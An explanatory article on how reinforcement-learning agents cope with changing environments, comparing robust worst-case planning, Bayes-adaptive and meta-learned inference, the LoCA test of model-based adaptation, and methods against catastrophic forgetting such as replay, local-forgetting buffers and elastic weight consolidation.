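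V(s) = max over a of {R(s, a) + γ · min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′)}

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains the plausible probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. To solve the equation, the agent starts with any values and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 passes.

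This method assumes rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. Without it, even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Grand-Clément proves this using the classic puzzle of whether some route through a network visits every town exactly once and ends where it started. The MDP in the proof pays a reward only in the starting town, so the adversary lowers the policy's return by delaying each visit there. A constraint linking the probabilities of all the towns limits the average delay, and the adversary can achieve the smallest conceivable return only if the route exists. An algorithm that calculates the worst case would therefore also solve the puzzle.

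Rectangularity makes the agent more pessimistic because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. Without the safe action, an agent in the example could choose left or right by coin toss and average 5 per episode in either world. A rectangular set treats the two actions separately, so it also contains a world where neither gives any reward, and the coin toss averages 0 there.

In return, the robust policy keeps its guarantee however often the environment changes, without change detection or restarts, provided that every change stays within the rectangular set. Grand-Clément considers an adversary that may choose new transitions at every step, after seeing the state and the action. Against a fixed policy, this adversary can do no more damage than one that makes a single choice from the set, so the guarantee still holds.

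### Is the worst case too cautious?

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. Few environments change in ways chosen to hurt the agent. A bridge closure, for instance, doesn't depend on which route the driver prefers. The hedge in the example gives up an expected 45 points if the world is fixed and 36 if it switches with probability 0.1.

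Some methods relax the objective by maximising the average return over a quantile of the plausible models instead of planning for the single worst one, which gives up part of the worst-case guarantee.

Another reply keeps the whole worst-case guarantee and chooses more carefully among the policies that tie for it. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible environments. One policy returns 1 in both, and another returns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The worst-case objective rates them as equal, although nobody would prefer the first policy. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes choosing a policy that has the best worst-case return and also does well in more favorable environments.

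The objection also leaves out that a worst-case agent may be able to learn. Grand-Clément shows this with two possible worlds much like A and B. If the world is one of the two and never changes, the policy with the best worst case guesses at random once and then acts on the result. In the example, this policy earns an expected 95 in either world, so even a worst-case agent should prefer it to the safe action.

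Learning stops helping once the set contains every mixture of the two worlds. In an even mixture, left and right each give a reward of 10 at random half the time, so past results don't help predict which will be rewarded next, and the best guarantee falls to 50. Margins of error around observed frequencies normally include such mixtures. Grand-Clément proves that for rectangular sets of this kind, some fixed policy is always among the best. Much of robust planning's caution therefore comes from assuming that later experience won't narrow down the possibilities, which is often wrong.

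### Making the belief part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive agent is built to use that later experience. It has a belief b, a probability distribution over possible environments, and treats the belief as part of its state. A driver's state is then both a place on the map and an opinion about whether the bridge is open. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the Bellman equation for this larger problem as

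V(s, b) = max over a of {R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a)V(s′, b′)}

Here P(s′ | s, b, a) is the chance of reaching s′, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible, and b′ is the belief after applying Bayes' rule to what happened.

The equation assigns value to the next belief as well as the next state, so giving up immediate reward for information can be worthwhile. Suppose left and right in the example gave a reward of 8 instead of 10 when they matched the world. A first guess would then yield only 4 on average, less than the safe 5, but it would lead to nine rewards of 8 and an expected total of 76. A policy that solves the equation makes this guess without a separate rule for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car that refines its belief about how slippery the track is. Meanwhile, it usually scores less than a car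 whose driver knew the track from the start.

The standard version assumes that the environment is unknown but fixed. As evidence accumulates, surprising observations change the agent's belief less and less, much as they would change an estimate updated with a learning rate of 1/n. To respond to change, the agent must include change in its model. The agent earning 86 does this by allowing a 10% chance of a switch.

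Most problems are too hard to solve exactly. *VariBAD* (2019), which introduced an early approximation, calls the task "hopelessly intractable" for two reasons. Updating the belief is often too hard to compute, and even with a correct belief, planning is too hard because the agent must plan for every belief it might come to hold. For example, with ten slot machines that either pay or don't, and no other states, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible tallies of each machine's wins and losses after 100 plays, and each tally can lead to a different belief.

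### Learning to infer

Meta-reinforcement learning moves most of this computation into training. The designer generates many environments, and in each one the agent plays several episodes without clearing its memory in between. Training adjusts a neural network's weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes, so the agent can learn to experiment early when this leads to better choices later.

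After training, the weights stay fixed. A recurrent network stores everything the agent learns about a new environment in its hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step. In a transformer, this information is in the context, the record of past observations, actions and rewards that it takes as input. The agent can therefore adapt to a new environment (plasticity) without changing the weights that hold what it learned in training (stability).

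*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the history contains everything needed to compute the belief. A network that reads the history can therefore, in principle, learn the Bayes-optimal policy without applying Bayes' rule. Theory and experiments show that it does so in bandits, which are choices between actions with no states. It may struggle when exploration takes many steps and is quite different from the behaviour that later earns reward.

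In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent experiments and found that its strategy matched neither standard model-free learning nor model-based planning. The network stored intermediate results in its memory and retrieved them when it had to choose.

An early demonstration was RL² (Duan et al., 2016), which used a recurrent network whose memory carried over between episodes. In game-like environments, the network learned to improve on its early mistakes, according to *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025).

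Liu and colleagues applied the idea to walking robots. They trained a transformer in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots, varying masses, joints and motor strength. Its memory reached back up to 18 seconds and persisted through falls. They then tested it on ten real robot designs absent from the training set, in 1,000 simulated environments each, and scored how far each robot got towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

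The transformer averaged 0.96 initially and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on each robot. A transformer that received the robot's exact measurements but had a much shorter memory scored 0.78, which suggests that long experience with a robot's body can help more than a description of it. A recurrent network trained in the same way scored only 0.37, so the choice of network also matters.

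On physical hardware, a rolling robot began to walk when its wheels were locked and went back to rolling when they were unlocked. A robot whose lower legs were cut off stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then found a way to walk on the stumps. These were individual demonstrations, but they show a fixed network adapting to a change in the dynamics and, in the wheel case, adapting back when the change ended.

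Language models can learn to explore in the same way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a language model with 4 billion parameters three attempts at each task and had it write a reflection after every failure. Training rewarded success on later attempts as well as the current one. In Minesweeper, the model solved 44% of boards within one attempt and 74% within three. The best model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, on the same number of attempts, went from 52% to 55%. The meta-trained model did worse on the first attempt because it used that attempt to gather information.

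It also did better on types of household task it had not trained on, with 81% success against the other model's 58% on one type and 50% against 36% on another. Both models did much worse on the second type than on the tasks they had trained on.

In *Vintix II*, the largest of these experiments, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating, and tested it on 46 new tasks. With expert demonstrations in its context, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's score in four domains. With an empty context, it did about as well as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains but fell behind on two sets of robot-hand and arm tasks. As the researchers added demonstrations, the model's range of likely actions narrowed, as it would for an agent whose belief was becoming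 more certain.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) directly compared inference with hedging in offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't collect more. The simplest test had two slot machines, and the dataset contained only plays of the first, which paid half the time. A sufficiently cautious agent never played the second. An agent trained on many plausible versions of the second machine tried it briefly, then kept playing whichever machine paid more. Over 100 plays, this agent lost a little when the second machine was worse and gained clearly when it was better.

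On 33 larger datasets, the method, NEUBAY, roughly matched the leading cautious methods overall and achieved the best reported results on seven. It did best where the data came from poor policies, because the cautious methods had little good behaviour to stay close to.

### Changes that nobody prepared for

Most of these experiments test whether an agent can work out a new task that then stays the same. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) argues that success on new tasks doesn't show that an agent can recover when its task changes midway. After a change, much of the context describes an environment that no longer exists, and an agent that relies on that context will act on outdated evidence. That evidence may become useful again if the old conditions return.

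*Vintix II* illustrates the risk because Polubarov and colleagues shuffled the context during training, so nothing in training favored giving recent experience more weight. If a task changed, old and new evidence would probably count equally until the old evidence dropped out of the context, which holds about 4,000 steps. Shuffling also removes the order of outcomes, which a learner needs to tell noise from drift.

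A more basic failure occurs when the real change lies outside the set or the training distribution. Suppose left and right both start to pay 0 in the safe-left-right example. The inferring agent chooses left, gets nothing and concludes that it is in world B. It then chooses right, gets nothing again and concludes that the world has switched to A. It alternates for all ten episodes without trying the safe action, because under its model a payoff of 0 on one side means the other side will probably pay. The hedging agent fails if the safe action stops paying.

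| Environment | Always safe | Inferring |
|---|---|---|
| World A or B, fixed | 50 | 95 |
| Switches with probability 0.1 | 50 | 86 |
| Adversary switches every time | 50 | as little as 0 |
| Left and right both pay 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Safe action pays 0, world fixed | 0 | 95 |

Experiments with trained agents show the same weakness. In a simple navigation task, *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) found that a meta-trained policy failed to generalise when the training tasks did not cover the target tasks. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites a comparison in which learned methods for solving optimisation problems failed on unfamiliar types of problems, while classical algorithms, which don't depend on a training distribution, still worked.

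However, broad training seems to produce strategies that extend some way beyond the training set. Liu and colleagues' network coped with robots that had only three working legs or walked on stilts, although it had trained on neither kind. No theorem establishes how far such strategies extend, whereas a robust policy's guarantee holds under a stated set of conditions.

An agent can limit the damage from a wrong model by checking whether the model still predicts what happens. When the world switches with probability 0.1, the inferring agent should see three failed predictions in a row only once in 1,000 tries. Suppose that after three failures in a row it always takes the safe action. If left and right both give a reward of 0, it earns nothing in the first four episodes and a total of 30 in the other six. Without the rule, it would earn nothing. In the world that switches with probability 0.1,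 the rule would trigger in fewer than 1% of ten-episode runs, so it would barely reduce the agent's reward there. The rule depends on having an action that remains safe when the model is wrong.

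## Experiments: changing the goal for model-free and model-based agents

In principle, a planner that corrects one part of its model can work out the consequences everywhere else. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to find out whether learning agents do this. The test is based on methods for detecting planning in people and animals.

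An episode in the test ends when the agent reaches one of two places, T1 or T2, on opposite sides of the environment. At first the reward is 4 at T1, 2 at T2 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent should head for T1 from most starting points. Later the reward at T1 drops to 1. Nothing else changes, but the agent should now head for T2 from almost everywhere.

T1 lies inside a zone that the agent can enter but can't leave. Training has three phases, and the agent isn't told when a new one begins. In Phase 1, T1 gives a reward of 4 and episodes start anywhere. In Phase 2, the reward at T1 drops to 1 and every episode starts inside the zone, so the agent sees the new reward repeatedly but gets no new experience outside the zone. In Phase 3, the reward at T1 is still 1 and episodes start anywhere again. If the agent could leave the zone during Phase 2, it could relearn by trial and error, which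 a model-free agent can also do.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) simplified the scoring, and later studies adopted this version. The researchers periodically switch learning off and measure the agent's average return from starting points across the whole environment. They call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best possible return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in Phase 1. If an agent never masters Phase 1, they don't judge its adaptivity. Learning speed doesn't affect the result, because Phase 2 can last as long as the agent needs. Phase 3 is optional but helps rule out other explanations for a failure, such as a learning rate that has decayed to almost zero.

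### A corridor with two exits

In a corridor of five cells, T1 is just past cell 1 at the left end and T2 is just past cell 5 at the right end. Cell 1 is the one-way zone. T1 and T2 are each three steps from cell 3, and the reward arrives on the third step. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking left from cell 3 to T1 is worth 0.9² × 4 = 3.24, and walking right to T2 is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. After the change, walking left is worth only 0.81.

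| Cell | Best value and direction before | Best value and direction after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the zone) | 4.00, left | 1.00, left |
| 2 | 3.60, left | 1.46, right |
| 3 | 3.24, left | 1.62, right |
| 4 | 2.92, left | 1.80, right |
| 5 | 2.62, left | 2.00, right |

Before the change, the agent does best to walk left, even from cell 5, which is next to T2. Afterwards, it does best to walk right, even from cell 2.

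A model-free agent spends Phase 2 in cell 1, and its stored value for that cell falls from 4 to 1. The temporal-difference rule would update the value of cell 2 the next time the agent stepped from cell 2 into cell 1, but that never happens in Phase 2, no matter how many episodes the agent spends in cell 1. In cell 3, the stored value of going left is therefore still 3.24, which is more than the stored value of going right. When tested there, the agent goes left and gets a return of 0.81.

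A planner also learns in cell 1 that T1's reward is now 1. Its model from Phase 1 still stores how the cells connect and that T2's reward is 2. It can therefore simulate both walks from cell 3, compare their returns of 0.81 and 1.62, and turn right, even though it hasn't visited cell 3 since the change.

Many planners also store values and use the model to update them. The correction then takes longer because outdated values are updated from other outdated values. Even after the value of cell 1 has dropped to 1, cell 2 still has a value of 2.92 because it leads to cell 3, which has an old value of 3.24. Since there is no longer a reward of 4, discounting gradually removes the excess. If the planner updates all the cells once per pass, the agent turns right in cell 3 after seven passes, and all the values are correct after nine.

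### Three similar planners, one of which adapts

The original test measured behaviour only in Phase 3. It started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2 and recorded how often the agent reached T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is the total shortfall over training. A LoCA regret of 10,000 is equivalent to failing every test for 10,000 training steps, and 0 means the agent behaved correctly from the start of Phase 3.

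Van Seijen and colleagues used a 25-by-4 grid to compare several planners with Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that adjusts the values of recent states and actions after every step. The middle column shows the regret of agents that learned the second task from scratch, without Phases 1 and 2, and the right-hand column shows the LoCA regret.

| Method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
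| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Planner that recomputes all values at every step | 7,290 | 0 |
| One-step model, updates only the current state | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two-step model, updates only the current state | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five-step model, updates only the current state | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The planner that recomputed everything still scored 0 when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth, and when they multiplied the number of states by five by adding an irrelevant random variable. The test therefore separates planning from the speed of learning. In the bottom three rows, models that looked further ahead learned the second task faster from scratch but adapted far worse, which shows that performance on a single task can be misleading. With the five-step model, nothing the agent had learned in the first two phases helped it.

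Wan and colleagues made the same point with three planners. All three learned a table of transitions and rewards in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction, and updated the value of one state per time step. The first used a one-step model and picked the state to update at random. The second differed from the first only in always updating the state that the agent was in. The third differed from the first only in using a model that predicted two steps ahead. The planners did about equally well in Phase 1, but only the first adapted in Phase 2.

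Updating values only where the agent is (failure mode 1) leaves most of the environment with outdated values. In the corridor, such a planner corrects only cell 1. When tested in cell 3, it looks one step ahead and steps left, because the old values are 3.60 in cell 2 and 2.92 in cell 4. From cell 2, the values are 1 on the left and 3.24 on the right, so it steps back to cell 3. It goes back and forth until time runs out and never collects a reward. The two planners that failed the test also spent most of Phase 2's tests moving back and forth. Sarsa(λ) outscored them because it still walked to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

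The third planner's model depended on the old policy (failure mode 2). The state two steps ahead depends on the second action, which the agent chose in Phase 1 to reach T1. In the corridor, an agent that steps right from cell 3 and then follows its old policy returns to cell 3. A two-step model therefore predicts that stepping right leaves the agent where it started, and the planner finds no route from the middle to T2. A one-step model avoids this problem because it records only the immediate result of each action.

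### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model and uses it for tree search, had set records on Atari games. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it in 2020 on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom at almost zero speed. At its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). It clearly gained something from its model but fell well short of a perfect score on a simple task.

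Raising the number of simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference. Wan and colleagues suspect that failure mode 1 is partly responsible, because MuZero trains its value estimates only on states along the paths it has taken. The ends of the Mountain Car task are 80 to 120 steps away, and a search with 100 simulations is unlikely to reach that far. It therefore has to rely on the value estimates, which are out of date everywhere except near T1.

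PlaNet and DreamerV2 both learn a neural-network world model from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for good action sequences as it acts, while DreamerV2 uses imagined experience to train a policy. PlaNet couldn't solve Mountain Car, so that task couldn't show whether it adapts to a changed goal. In 2022 Wan and colleagues tested both agents on an easier problem, in which a two-jointed arm must move its tip to one of two targets. Both did well in Phase 1 and failed in Phase 2.

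The researchers ran two versions of each agent. One kept every transition in its replay buffer, so most of its training data came from Phase 1 for a long time. Its model kept overestimating the reward at T1 because outdated data interfered with new data (failure mode 3). *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment of the same kind, in which DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the end of Phase 2, as a model would if it were trained on equal numbers of 4s and 1s. The versions that kept all their data also did badly in Phase 3, when they could explore the whole environment.

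For the other version, the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The model then learned the correct reward for T1 but lost its predictions for everywhere else, because the buffer no longer held the data needed to maintain them. This is catastrophic forgetting caused by too little old data in the buffer (failure mode 4). Emptying the buffer at the right moment requires knowing when the task has changed, but even a perfect change detector would not have prevented the forgetting if the agents had responded by discarding everything.

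### The interference-forgetting dilemma

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call the choice between large and small buffers the interference-forgetting dilemma. A formula from Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, helps to explain why no single buffer size solves it. Suppose an agent estimates a number from n₁ old observations and n₂ new ones, all with noise variance σ², and the true number has moved by M in between. The weight on the old average that minimises the expected squared error is

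β = (σ²/n₂)/(M² + σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂)

With 100 old observations, 10 new ones and a noise variance of 1, the old data should get 91% of the weight if the value being estimated hasn't changed. If it has changed by 3, as the reward at T1 does, the old data should get about 1%. The LoCA test requires both weightings, since M is 3 at T1 and 0 everywhere else. A rule that weights the whole buffer the same way will be wrong either at T1 or everywhere else.

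In a small grid world with 256 states, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tried buffers that held from 25,600 transitions up to all 1.8 million in the experiment. With the two largest buffers, the agent came close to the best possible return for a while in Phase 2, and then its performance declined. The researchers attribute the decline to the loss of Phase 1 data as the buffer filled up, but that can't explain the decline with the largest buffer, which had room for everything. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) points out that agents usually draw their training batches at random, so the model becomes skewed towards whatever is most common in the buffer. This fits better, because it means an agent can neglect old data without deleting any. In that paper's account of the same set-up, Phase 1 lasts 300,000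 steps and Phase 2 lasts 1.5 million, so by the end five out of six transitions in the largest buffer come from the zone around T1.

### Remedies

The first agent with function approximation to pass the test was a modified version of linear Dyna. In Dyna, a design by Richard Sutton, an agent learns from both real experience and experience simulated with its model. In the linear version, each state activates a few of many features, and the model and the values are weighted sums of those features. Learning about one state changes the predictions for only a few others, which limits forgetting. The agent learns its one-step model directly from new experience, so it has no store of old rewards to interfere with the new ones.

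The original linear Dyna still failed because it planned from artificial inputs with a single feature switched on, which don't resemble any real state. Wan and colleagues made it adapt by having it plan from stored examples of states that the agent had visited. On Mountain Car, their adaptive linear Dyna came close to the best possible return in Phase 2 at every level of randomness they tried, while Sarsa(λ) and the original linear Dyna did not adapt.

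The method stopped working when neural networks replaced the linear functions. Further experiments varied the size of the buffer and tried filling half of each training batch with transitions that had led to a reward. Even the best combination produced a poor policy in Phase 2, and with longer training the model completely forgot the reward at T2.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved this problem in 2023 by changing which transition the agent deletes. An ordinary full buffer drops its oldest transition. Their local-forgetting buffer, LoFo, drops the oldest of the stored transitions that started close to the new one, once there are too many of them. In the corridor, each new visit to cell 1 would push out an old record of T1 giving a reward of 4, while the records from cells 2 to 5 would stay in place.

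To use LoFo, the agent needs a measure of how close states are to each other. At the start of training, it takes random actions and trains a network to turn each state into a list of numbers, so that states one action apart get similar lists and other states get different ones. The network then stays fixed. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, which may pass through outdated areas, so for these agents LoFo keeps the sequences but blanks out the outdated rewards.

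A neural-network version of Dyna passed the test on Mountain Car and in the grid world when it used LoFo. PlaNet and DreamerV2, also with LoFo, passed it on the arm task, and DreamerV2 passed a version in which the targets moved between episodes. DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1, as it should. On Mountain Car, the LoFo buffer held about 30,000 transitions at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the ordinary buffer that had worked best. The failures of 2022 therefore depended on which data the networks trained on and were not an unavoidable result of using neural networks.

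Alver and colleagues divided the model as well as the data. Their agent explores at random, groups states by the rewards they give, and creates a partial model for each group. In every run it found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. A classifier checks for rewards that don't fit any group. When T1 starts to give a reward of 1, the agent deletes the stored data for the T1 group and retrains only that group's model, so learning about T1 can't overwrite what it knows about T2. It also draws equal amounts of data from every group, which prevents the skew towards common transitions.

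Keeping three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time as keeping one. A second version shares most of the network and separates only the parts that predict reward, so it uses about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Both versions passed the test with Dyna, and the shared version passed it with PlaNet and Dreamer. All these agents adapted much faster than agents with LoFo.

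Alver and colleagues also introduced two harder versions of the test. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward, and LoCA2 also introduces a 20% chance of slipping in the zone around T1 in Phase 2. They report similar results on both. However, the noise is mild. The drop in reward from 4 to 1 is at least four times the noise's standard deviation, so the agent can usually distinguish a changed reward from a noisy one.

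The slippery zone is also a weaker test than it seems. When the lighter version detects a change, it freezes all of its network except the part that predicts reward for the affected group, so it can't learn the new transitions. It can pass without them because an agent in the zone reaches T1 whether it slips or not, and slipping hardly affects which end is better from elsewhere. LoCA2 therefore shows that these agents can adapt to a new reward despite a change in the dynamics, but not that they can revise their knowledge of the dynamics, as a driver must after a bridge closes.

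### Newer world models

As of late 2026, there appear to be no published LoCA results for DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor, or for any newer world model. An October 2026 review by Meinert and colleagues still relies on the 2022 experiments to discuss the test. It is therefore unclear whether current agents would pass or fail in the same way. Three studies from 2026 do test DreamerV3 on related problems.

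Yang and colleagues changed the dynamics of a simulated walking robot and compared a buffer that kept every transition with one that kept only the latest 10,000. The scores are average returns after the change, over five runs.

| Change | Full buffer | Latest 10,000 only |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 |
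| No change | 936 | 735 |

Forgetting helped after a large permanent change but did harm when the old conditions came back or had never gone away. After a smaller permanent change, with the motors at 60% strength, the full buffer was still better by 154 points. A random sample of 10,000 transitions from the robot's whole history did worse than either buffer after the large permanent change, so the benefit came from having recent data and not just from having less. With TD-MPC2, another world-model agent, forgetting brought no clear benefit after permanent damage to a motor but still did harm when conditions alternated.

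*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) had DreamerV3 monitor its prediction errors and cut its buffer to the latest 10,000 transitions when the errors jumped suddenly. When gravity doubled, it detected the change within 200 to 1,000 frames, with no false alarms beforehand. In runs where the cut came exactly at the change, the agent later averaged 459, compared with 256 for an agent that kept everything. After a milder change, to 1.5 times normal gravity, the agent that cut its buffer reached only about 716, while the one that kept everything recovered to about 900. Each comparison used three runs from a single starting checkpoint, so the exact figures are uncertain.

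Unlike a LoCA agent, these robots kept collecting data wherever they walked after the change, so they never had to work out what a local discovery meant for places they no longer visited. The experiments show that DreamerV3 still faces the interference-forgetting dilemma, but they don't show how well it would plan around a change it had seen in only one place.

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, points to a different weakness, in which the actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions, stops using knowledge that the world model still holds. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in a row and kept all the data. On one of the earlier tasks, the agent's score fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. But its world model could still tell rewarded from unrewarded moments in that task about as well as it had just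 after learning it.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill using only imagined experience. DreamerV3's normal reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts worked in all three. The study is small, and it didn't involve outdated rewards because the old tasks had not changed. Still, it suggests that an agent of this type could fail after a goal change even with a correct model, a possibility that none of the four failure modes covers.

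### From small tests to large tasks

An agent therefore needs more than a model to adapt to a new goal. The model has to stay accurate in places the agent no longer visits, and the agent has to apply the new information to those places and then act on it. PlaNet and DreamerV2 had models good enough to achieve nearly the best possible return in Phase 1, but both failed to adapt.

Failures in such small environments are more informative than successes. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that a test problem needn't be complicated, because it is meant to test how an agent adapts, not whether it can solve hard problems. If an agent can't redirect itself when a single reward changes in a simple task, we have little reason to trust it to do so in a complex one. In practice, though, the failure might only delay the agent. An agent that kept walking to T1 would pass through the cells on the way and could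 correct their values. In the tabular experiment, all the planners reached the best policy in Phase 3.

Passing the LoCA test is weaker evidence about large tasks. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues stress that LoCA is a tool for analyzing one ability, not a benchmark. In their arm task, a target is about 25 actions away on average, and they warn that longer tasks may require better planning as well as better data. LoFo and partial models both rely on random exploration to cover the environment at the start, which works in a small grid but not where interesting states are hard to reach. The test also favors partial models because its rewards divide the environment neatly into three regions. In a larger task, a new goal might change rewards in many places at once, and states that look alike might need different corrections.

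The test also doesn't measure how much computation the agent needs to adapt. In the grid world, the agent had 1.5 million steps in Phase 2 to work out the consequences of one new reward for 256 states. That much computation is feasible in a small grid, but given Papadimitriou and Peng's worst-case result, passing the test there doesn't show that the agent could adapt in a reasonable time in an environment with billions of states.

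## Experiments: slow drift, forgetting and successor features

LoFo and partial models help an agent discard data that a change has made wrong. Most research on forgetting instead aims to keep skills that still work but that the agent isn't practising. The main methods are replay, elastic weight consolidation (a penalty for changing important weights) and synaptic consolidation (a slow-moving memory of each weight's past values).

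### Replay

An agent that uses replay keeps training on stored experience of old tasks while it learns a new one. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CLEAR, which trains on half new data and half replayed data. On the replayed half, CLEAR also penalises the network for drifting from the action probabilities and value estimates it had when it collected the data.

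Rolnick and colleagues trained one network on three 3D navigation tasks in rotation. The scores are average rewards over the whole of training.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network in rotation, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| One network in rotation, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
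| One network in rotation, stored data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

Without replay, the network scored 38% to 45% less than separate networks. With CLEAR, the largest shortfall was 9%.

A growing buffer might slow new learning, because new experience makes up less and less of it. To test this, the researchers inserted a fourth task at different points in the rotation. CLEAR learned it equally well at every point. An agent that trained only on stored data did worse the later the task appeared.

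None of these tasks changed, so the old behaviour was always worth keeping. Meinert and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can revise behaviour that has become wrong. In the corridor from the previous section, CLEAR's penalty would tend to keep the agent walking to T1 after the reward there dropped.

Replay may also protect only part of an agent. In Nijjer's experiments with DreamerV3, it preserved the world model while the actor lost a skill. Nijjer's remedy, dream rehearsal, interrupts training on a new task every 2,000 steps. The actor then imagines attempts at each earlier task and learns to imitate the best quarter of them. The agent kept all four skills in all three runs with rehearsal, but never did with plain replay. Imitating stored real successes also kept all four, but the most fragile skill ended at an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.82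 for dream rehearsal. The tasks were small grid worlds, and rehearsal needs more computation as the number of tasks grows.

World models also forget if nothing refreshes their old knowledge. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a TD-MPC agent that learned several grid-world tasks one after another. Its model ended up accurate only in the region that mattered for the current task. DRAGO, a method that rehearses synthetic experience, retained most of the earlier knowledge.

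### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects an old task without replaying its data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, have a network that already knows task A learn task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is the importance of that weight for task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which, near a good solution, measures how sharply the loss on task A rises when the weight changes.

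Suppose a weight θ is at 0 after task A and the loss on task B is ½(θ − 1)², so task B alone would move it to 1. With the penalty, the best value is 1/(1 + λF). A weight that is important to task A, with λF = 9, moves only to 0.1, while an unimportant one, with λF = 0.1, moves to 0.91. The method works if the network can learn task B mainly by changing weights that task A hardly uses. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to every weight equally, the network forgot less of task A but couldn't learn task B properly.

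They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time with repeat visits. Each game added at most 1 point, for reaching human level, to a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training, the agents never reached a total of 1, because learning each game destroyed their skill at the others. With EWC, they learned to play several games. The EWC penalty wasn't their only protection against forgetting, because they also had a module that recognised the current game, a separate short-term buffer for each game and a few game-specific parameters.

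Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the EWC paper *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* on image tasks, under the same title, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. The penalty doesn't account for whether an old solution is still correct, so after a goal change it protects outdated weights as strongly as useful ones.

### Fast and slow variables

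The original EWC needs task boundaries to be given or inferred, because it records the weights to protect when a task ends. Synaptic consolidation relies on the difference between fast and slow learning rates, so it doesn't need these boundaries. Ten steps after a jump, an estimate with a rate of 0.3 has moved 97% of the way to the new mean (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while one with a rate of 0.01 has moved about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the old mean then returns, the fast estimate has to undo nearly the whole jump and the slow one only about a tenth of it.

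Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, combined fast and slow variables in a model of a synapse, the connection between two neurons. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Each later beaker is wider and has a narrower tube leading out of it, so its level changes more slowly. A lasting change gradually spreads down the row. After a brief change, liquid flowing back from the later beakers helps to restore the old level. The level u of a beaker in the middle of the row follows

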